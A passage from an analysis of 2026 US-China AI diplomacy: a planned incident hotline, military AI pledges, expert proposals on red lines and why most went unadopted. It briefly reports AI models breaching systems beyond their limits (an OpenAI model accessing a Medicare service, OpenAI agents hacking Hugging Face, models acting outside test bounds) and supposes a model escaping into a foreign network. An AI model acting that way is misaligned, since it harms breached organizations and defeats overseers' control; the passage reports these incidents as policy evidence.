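ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September wording from both governments. "Super intelligence" in the American title is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean that the talks are about machines more capable than humans. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but China's text still uses "AI".

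The disagreement over military AI matters more. In Lima, both governments announced the promise about nuclear weapons. For Shenzhen, the only source is Bessent, who gave two versions in the same interview. The broad version covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrow one covers only the launch of a "major military operation". A ship's defense system that fires on its own at an incoming missile might violate the broad version but not the narrow one.

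Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account, and China's disarmament ambassador had said in June that weapons should remain under human control. China may have agreed to something close to what Bessent described, but until Beijing confirms it, nobody should treat it as a commitment by both countries.

Trump was vaguer, telling NBC that the leaders favored minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, since Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

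It is unclear whether the AI session due in November took place. As of November 17 the governments had not announced a date, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later doesn't mention one. If officials held the session, they publicized it much less than the first one, which Chinese state media reported almost immediately in September. The governments could also count the leaders' own conversation as the session, because their September statements promised only a next "exchange". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

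### Doubts about the incident channel

As far as is publicly known, the channel is still only a plan. Bessent described it as one at a gala in New York on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement specified who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report, or how the other side should respond to an alert.

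These gaps could make the channel useless in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. A warning could make things worse if the country receiving it suspected a cover story.

China has also failed to answer a hotline before. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls on the military crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blamed the way the Chinese state works, writing in January 2026 that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), another Reuters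 story, includes both her objection and the experts' warning that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI-driven cyber operation was an attack.

How much a slow reply from Beijing matters depends on the message. If an American model escaped into a Chinese network, a warning from Washington would be useful even if nobody in Beijing replied until the next day. But if the Americans found a Chinese system in their own network, they would need to know quickly whether Beijing had sent it. A warning from China would also be slow, because to send it quickly, officials would have to admit a failure before their leaders had approved the wording.

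A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would have been no faster unless OpenAI had told Washington first. California's new law requires developers to report serious incidents, but only to the state, which would not run the channel.

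Defenders of the talks mostly argue that starting modestly is better than waiting for trust. Bessent concedes that the two countries' interests may diverge and describes the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks and misunderstandings. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level and military contacts could make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

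Chow reports that some former American officials think the talks will give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

These are good reasons to hold the talks, but they don't address Freeman's point, because none of them explains why a Chinese official would answer the phone next time. The military memorandum might address it if it let duty officers send certain messages without waiting for the leadership. China's one-page statement on the September summit didn't include that kind of detail.

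### What the experts had proposed

The proposals closest in timing to the channel came from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who have both taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The two published their recommendations in early September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit.

Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked might not be able to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

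Jiang proposes red lines against AI that, on its own, decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and health care, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The agreement that Bessent announced ten weeks later has this problem.

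Jiang's hotline would connect the two militaries. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

The red lines that the scientists drew up in Beijing were meant to rule out systems capable of carrying out damaging cyberattacks on their own. Sisson and Jiang would let countries keep such systems but restrict what the systems may attack without a human decision. This restriction is probably easier for a military to accept, but just as hard for a rival to check.

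The table grades these proposals and the scientists' requests against what the governments announced.

| Proposal | Date | Closest official result | Early enough? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities for AI incidents and a joint contingency plan (IDAIS, Venice) | September 2024 | Incident channel | Yes | Textual match, weak |
| Cooperation against AI misuse by non-state actors (IDAIS, London) | April 2026 | May agreement to hold talks | Barely | Textual match, weak |
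| Exchange of information on AI-enabled cyber threats (IDAIS, London) | April 2026 | Incident channel | Yes | Textual match, weak |
| Military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | September 2026 | Incident channel | Probably not | Textual match, moderate |
| Human authority over the most dangerous cyberattacks (Sisson) | September 2026 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Yes | Textual match, weak |
| Ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems (Jiang) | September 2026 | None | Yes | No trace |
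| Shared definition of human control (Jiang) | September 2026 | None | Yes | No trace |

The London scientists finished meeting on April 19, less than four weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing. They had said that the United States and China had a special responsibility to prevent terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, so an agreement to hold talks on AI safety was a step in the direction they wanted. But diplomats prepare for months before a state visit, and the published results of this one don't mention non-state actors.

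Their requests from Venice had much longer to take effect. Some of the people around IDAIS kept working on the subject, and Concordia AI and its partners held their closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025. By the time the governments agreed on a channel, the idea that they should warn each other about AI accidents had been circulating among Chinese and American experts for at least two years. That makes some indirect influence plausible, but it also means nobody can tell which meeting an official got the idea from, if it came from a meeting at all.

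Sisson and Jiang probably published too late to have suggested the channel. Officials were already planning the AI talks when the recommendations appeared, and American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met in Washington. Sisson and Jiang could have passed on their ideas privately during earlier rounds of their dialogue. Reuters says the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions" but does not name an official who used it. It also reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

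Two other proposals are narrower. One, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a plan for a US-China dialogue on AI incidents, and it resembles what the governments announced in September. The similarity is at most in the wording. It would be stronger evidence of influence if someone on Bessent's team turned out to have used the plan while preparing the New York session.

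NTI, the non-profit behind the fail-safe workshops, issued a statement on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, but the AI results of the summits do not mention biology. This is a little surprising because biological weapons seem like one of the easier subjects to agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council on September 23 that a ban on using AI to make them was the kind of small agreement every country could accept (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

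Amodei also called for a global alert system, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg points out that Bessent's proposal was similar. But Bessent had met He in New York before the two executives spoke, so the proposal probably did not come from their speeches.

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council on the same day that AI should be something that "demonstrably remains under our control". A day later, Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI "always under human control". Xi had said almost the same thing in Shanghai in July, and the phrase goes back to China's ethical norms of 2021, so the resemblance Roytburg saw to the Council's speakers is misleading.

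The experts may also have had the wrong contacts. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants know diplomats, defense officials and arms-control specialists. Those contacts are useful in China, where the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI. But the 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations led by the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2025, had served under Biden, so his old colleagues were mostly out of office. The experts' contacts might have given them influence before Lima, but probably gave them much less under Trump.

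No US or Chinese official has publicly named a dialogue or an expert proposal as the source of the 2026 agreements. Neither the AI passages of the two September statements nor Bessent's reported remarks mention one. On this evidence, the agreements are connected to the earlier dialogues and proposals by matching text at most.

### Frightening models and a trade truce

A simpler explanation for the talks is that AI itself frightened both governments. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A month later, the two governments agreed to talk. The Los Angeles Times headlined its story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

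President Trump's June order on cyber testing and his administration's suspension of an Anthropic model support this explanation. Officials this worried about hacking at home had reason to raise it with China. Bessent also put pre-release checks on the agenda for the dialogue, as one would expect from a government that had just been surprised by a model.

Mythos may also explain why the scientists, who met in London the same month, chose cyberattacks by non-state actors as one of their two main subjects. If the scientists and the officials were both reacting to the same model, their conclusions would be similar even if neither group had listened to the other.

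The timing of the channel fits two later incidents better than it fits Mythos. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and in September the Australian government learned about the Medicare breach. Neither could have influenced the agreement in May, but they may help explain why the governments moved from general talks to a specific way of reporting accidents. The Hugging Face case also showed how entangled the two countries are. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defense, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

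Something besides fear must also have made talking attractive, because a government afraid of a rival's AI can instead cut the rival off. The United States did some of that too, tightening China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

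Improved relations are the most likely explanation for the 2026 talks. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each time their staffs had to find things to announce. A dialogue on AI required little of either government, was popular with analysts, and was easy to attach to trade talks already under way. The Geneva session had no such support. As Rani Martin warned about the Cold War, good relations can produce both expert meetings and official agreements.

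The alarming models probably put AI on the agenda, and the truce made it possible to agree on something. That leaves the experts the smaller role of having ideas ready when officials wanted them. The incident channel is the most likely example, since officials could see from a frightening model that they had a problem, but not that they should set up a hotline. But Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and any official could have thought of copying it.

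The next few months may help distinguish between these explanations. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks. If the truce lapses and the AI talks stop, they were mostly a by-product of better relations. If the two governments keep meeting about AI while they fight over tariffs, they must think the talks are useful in themselves, as the scientists have argued since 2023. On September 29, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China was willing to continue, but the truce was still holding then.

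## Requests that produced nothing, and the explanations offered

Two governments have at least announced a plan for the incident channel. Four of the scientists' most ambitious requests have not got that far: a third of AI research budgets for safety, an international body with joint emergency plans, shared funding for verification research, and red lines that bind every country. No law, treaty or company policy contains any of them, so all four get the lowest grade, "no trace". An absence is harder to establish than a match, because a company could meet a request without telling anyone. It helps to decide first what would count as meeting each request.

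### A third of research budgets

The Oxford signatories wanted a "minimum spending commitment" from leading developers, according to the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published. To meet this request, a company would have to promise in advance to spend a third of its research budget on safety, publish that budget and explain what it counted as safety. Spending a third in one year without having promised it would not be enough. A government would have to do the same with its research funding.

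No leading developer has announced such a commitment. Even the EU code of practice gives no figure.

The most useful number is from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the share the scientists wanted. Research driven by AI itself took about 12% in the same week. The estimate covers only one week and measures computing power, not spending. Safety's share of spending may be higher, because safety researchers may need fewer chips and more people than their colleagues do.

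The other evidence is rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many people at these companies work on safety and concluded that the investment looks like "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on more powerful systems. Olson is a columnist making a case, but nothing the companies have published suggests that they spend anywhere near a third on safety.

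A company could also reach the target by relabeling its work. Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs* that some safety techniques also make a model more useful. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer that counted all such training as safety research could raise its percentage without doing anything new.

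A week before the Oxford statement came out, a separate group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments for the same one third (Insurance Journal, 2023). If a developer ever adopted the figure, the change could not be credited to IDAIS alone.

The scientists themselves seem to have backed away from the one-third figure. In the version of the Venice recommendations that Noema printed "in full", research funds grow to "a third of AI research and development", while the version on the IDAIS website has only "a significant fraction". Someone evidently softened the number, and it does not reappear in the accounts of the Shanghai and London meetings.

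### An international body and emergency plans

The Venice signatories thought their proposed body might eventually set standards, check compliance and penalize states that fell short, for instance by limiting their access to markets. Founding a body to coordinate minimum safeguards and writing at least one joint plan for an AI emergency would be enough to meet the request, but states have done neither.

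A group of leaders and ministers, including heads of government, made a similar proposal in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The Venice recommendations also include standards, verification and thresholds, so the two texts match well on the idea, but not on the institution, which the leaders only want to explore. The call mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives" without naming any.

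*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories came from 21 countries and the European Commission. They included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Most of the developers that such an institution would supervise are in countries that did not sign. Britain may still act, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

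Several other initiatives cover one part of the emergency plan, the reporting of incidents:

- In Paris on November 9, 2026, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, reported.
- The US government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and told one official, Emil Michael, to establish ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.
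- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, is working on a common reporting framework. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, discussed the framework at the India AI summit in February, and it could one day grow into an international response center, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Reporting is the easiest part of the plan. The Venice signatories also wanted states to agree on how they would respond to a report, and wanted someone to check that the states could do so.

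### Shared research on verification

A single fund with contributions from two or more governments would count as a start on the verification funds proposed in Venice, but no such fund exists.

The Singapore Consensus lists research that a fund could support, and the OECD has put open-source safety and evaluation tools in an online catalogue. Both may help researchers, but neither funds verification.

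At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The scientists had nearly the same funders in mind for verification research. A government that pays for computing power gets something its own researchers can use, whereas verification research gives it little until a rival agrees to an inspection.

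### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The demand for binding red lines reached its largest audience outside IDAIS. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting, according to the campaign's press release, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that the call opened with more than 200 prominent signatories, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The total later passed 300.

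All four IDAIS founders signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and, as an organization, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). To support its case, the campaign notes on its website that top scientists from the United States and China have already asked for specific red lines. The dialogues probably influenced this campaign, but that is not the same as influencing a government.

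The signatories wanted an international agreement "by the end of 2026", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not say which red lines it should contain. The campaign's website gives examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or generate images of child sexual abuse, but the campaign endorses none of them and leaves scientists and diplomats to define the red lines in later talks. Governments therefore had 15 months to choose the red lines, negotiate a text and set up enforcement.

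The India summit was the first big opportunity. AI Safety Connect, whose New York event had hosted the Call's presentation, held a session there with Stuart Russell and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. Russell and the organization's founder had both signed the Call, but it does not appear in Digital Watch's long summary of the session. The speakers discussed incident reporting, testing tools and a possible slowdown. The following month, another group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government warned in a new appeal, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, that the gap in governance was "becoming a crisis".

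The UN's Global Dialogue in July was the natural place to take up the Call, but it produced no agreement on red lines. Two months later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The G7, a group of rich democracies, got further on one narrow subject when its leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts. That subject overlaps with one of the Call's examples, but the promise covers only seven governments and is not a global ban.

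At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Trump repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, though reports differ on an important word. He opposed "any form of robust regulation" according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, but "globalist" regulation according to Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The first version would also cover strict American laws, while the second concerns only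 international rules. The second fits better with what he had said in New York, and a reporter could easily mishear one word for the other. In either case, he ruled out what the Call asked for, although he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Four days later, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres urged states to develop his framework within a year, by November 2027. The Call's deadline is almost eleven months earlier, at the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, and governments will almost certainly miss it.

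The closest thing to a binding red line is a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, which are also on the Call's list of examples. At a New York forum cosponsored by six governments, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating one at a conference in November 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Even if negotiations start promptly, states could not finish a treaty by the end of 2026. Such a treaty would also restrict how armies use AI, while most of the Beijing red lines restrict what an AI system is able to do.

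### What former negotiators consider feasible

A small poll suggests that people who have negotiated with China would have predicted much of this. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and GovAI fellow, published the results in ChinaTalk in September 2026. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in official US-China dialogues and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

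Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50% on feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

- AI that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
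- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Five months earlier, the London scientists had chosen to focus on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. They may have been learning from their failures or reacting to better models.

The poll is too small to support much more than that. In a group of seven, one person who answers 5 instead of 2 raises the average by more than 0.4 points, which could easily push a topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel found the former officials through personal contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so the respondents may share Kimmel's outlook. All the former officials were American, so the poll included none from the other side of a negotiation. Some of the topics came from a paper on "promising" subjects for dialogue, so the list may have excluded the least promising ones. The high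 score for nuclear risk also partly reflects hindsight, because the two governments had already reached an agreement on it in 2024.

The former officials may be less optimistic than the Track II participants because they know about obstacles the participants haven't met, or because years of failed talks have made them too pessimistic. People who expect talks to fail also probably don't volunteer for Track II. Kimmel thinks the AI safety community needs to adapt its messages to policymakers "weathered by years of fractious dialogue", and that treaties are unlikely in the near term.

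### Testing the explanations

There are at least seven common explanations for why the scientists' requests failed. A good one should apply to the failures but not to the successes. The table pairs each explanation with a failure it might account for, and with something that a government or company did despite the same obstacle. (These successes match what a dialogue wanted, but the dialogue may not have caused them.)

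| Explanation | Failure it might account for | Success despite the same obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| High cost to whoever must act | A third of research budgets | OpenAI's pause in training, in part |
| No way to verify compliance | Binding red lines | The 2024 nuclear statement |
| No official responsible for the request | The international body | None |
| Vague wording | The Global Call | The 2024 nuclear statement |
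| Distrust between states | Shared verification research | The planned incident channel |
| Change of government | Global rules since 2025 | The planned incident channel |
| Companies absent | A third of research budgets | OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks |

Vague wording is the least convincing explanation. The scientists' request for one third of research budgets was among their most precise, and nobody adopted it. The nuclear statement does not specify what human control involves, which probably made it easier to sign. Vague wording matters more after an agreement than before it. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel describes the promise as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

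The same case shows the limits of the verification explanation. Governments sign promises that nobody can check, as they did in 2015 and in Lima, but they are much less willing to give something up in return for such a promise. The lack of verification can therefore explain why there is no enforceable ban on dangerous capabilities, but not why there is not even a symbolic statement listing a few red lines.

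Guest and Williams describe two kinds of **distrust**. Governments fear that participants in expert talks will spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, and that they will reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Joint research on verification could provoke both fears, because researchers have to handle real models to find out whether a method works. But Guest and Williams list agreement on red lines among the safer topics, so these fears don't explain the Global Call's failure well. A better explanation is suspicion that the other side wants to contain your country. Kimmel thinks that China may see proposals for a deal as attempts to contain it, and that it is racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position.

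Distrust doesn't explain everything. The 21 countries that signed the September call are mostly on good terms. They could have founded a small institution and invited others to join later, but they only suggested exploring the idea.

A **change of government** hurt the request for registration, since Trump revoked Biden's order. It explains the other failures less well. Biden's administration had almost 15 months after the Oxford statement and four months after the Venice one, and it adopted neither the one-third figure nor the international body. Trump's opposition gives good reason to expect no global rules while he is president. But his administration agreed to the incident channel, and it runs a pre-release review of models that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'". He seems to object more to giving other countries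 a say in checking AI models than to the checks themselves.

The **absence of companies** seemed a better explanation in 2025 than it does now. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had backed an earlier one-sentence statement on AI risk but did not endorse the Global Call. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* attributes the difference to the Global Call's demand for binding rules, since large developers prefer voluntary commitments.

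*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. That idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), not from the scientists' dialogues.

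If the companies' reluctance had been the main obstacle to binding rules, this should have made a big difference. It still may, since less than three months have passed, but so far the other obstacles have been enough to prevent such rules. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition. Having company staff take part didn't help with the budget request either. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing statement, which repeated the one-third figure, but neither company has announced that it will spend that much.

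No request in the table succeeded without a responsible official, and IDAIS's requests usually had none. The scientists mostly addressed "states". By contrast, the EU code had drafters with a mandate to write a text, California had a senator with a bill, and the nuclear statement had a national security adviser who was negotiating it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a related warning in India that standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them.

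The Global Call shows that a sympathetic official is not enough. Guterres wants something close to what its signatories asked for, but he can't make states agree to it. Two lawmakers who signed the Call helped put some limits on AI into law in their own jurisdictions, but they had no power to do so worldwide. Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

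The strongest explanation is that governments and companies have adopted the parts of the scientists' requests that required little of them and left out the more demanding parts. The nuclear statement did not change how either country controlled its weapons. Developers publish safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. These missing parts could force a company to delay a profitable model.

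Distrust and the difficulty of verification also discourage restraint partly because giving up a capability is a much bigger sacrifice if a rival might secretly keep it. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows that a company will sometimes make that sacrifice anyway. But OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had hacked another company and its own tests had alarmed it, while the scientists could only warn about the future.

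### The case for patience

Supporters of dialogue reply that three years is not long by the standards of the Cold War talks. The German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit but thought talks could lay the foundation for serious coordination in later years. Dialogues might also prevent harm without anyone noticing. For example, an official might stay calm in a crisis because a Chinese colleague once explained how a system works, and that effect would not appear in any policy.

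Both arguments could be true, but to be useful they need to rule out some outcome. As stated, they fit any outcome, because a supporter can always say that the results are still to come or that something worse would otherwise have happened.

If influence is merely slow, officials should start to use an idea in drafts and speeches before the final decision, and more of them should do so over time. By this standard there is some hope for the proposed international body, an idea that appeared in a scientists' statement in 2024 and in a call by heads of government in 2026. There is very little hope for the one-third figure, since even the scientists have stopped asking for it.

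Guterres's new deadline is a more definite test of the case for patience. That case will be weaker if November 2027 and Britain's G20 presidency both pass with only more appeals, especially if the campaigners then pick another date without explaining why it would be different. If states do agree on a framework, its drafting records may show whether anyone used the scientists' work.

The claim about invisible prevention is harder to test, but there are some cases from 2026 to examine. The German Marshall Fund lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot acted outside the limits of a test or broke into other organizations' systems. The United States and China both had accidents they might have wanted to explain to each other. If contacts from the dialogues helped, the people involved should eventually be able to say who called whom and what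 changed. If officials had such contacts in a serious incident and ignored them, as China ignored the military crisis line in 2023, that would count against the claim.

Giving dialogues more time can also delay change, and some of the critics Kimmel describes think China benefits from long negotiations for that reason. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, either to look responsible or to stall binding rules. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a dialogue from one that was slowly succeeding, but one warning sign would be officials citing the talks as a reason not to regulate.
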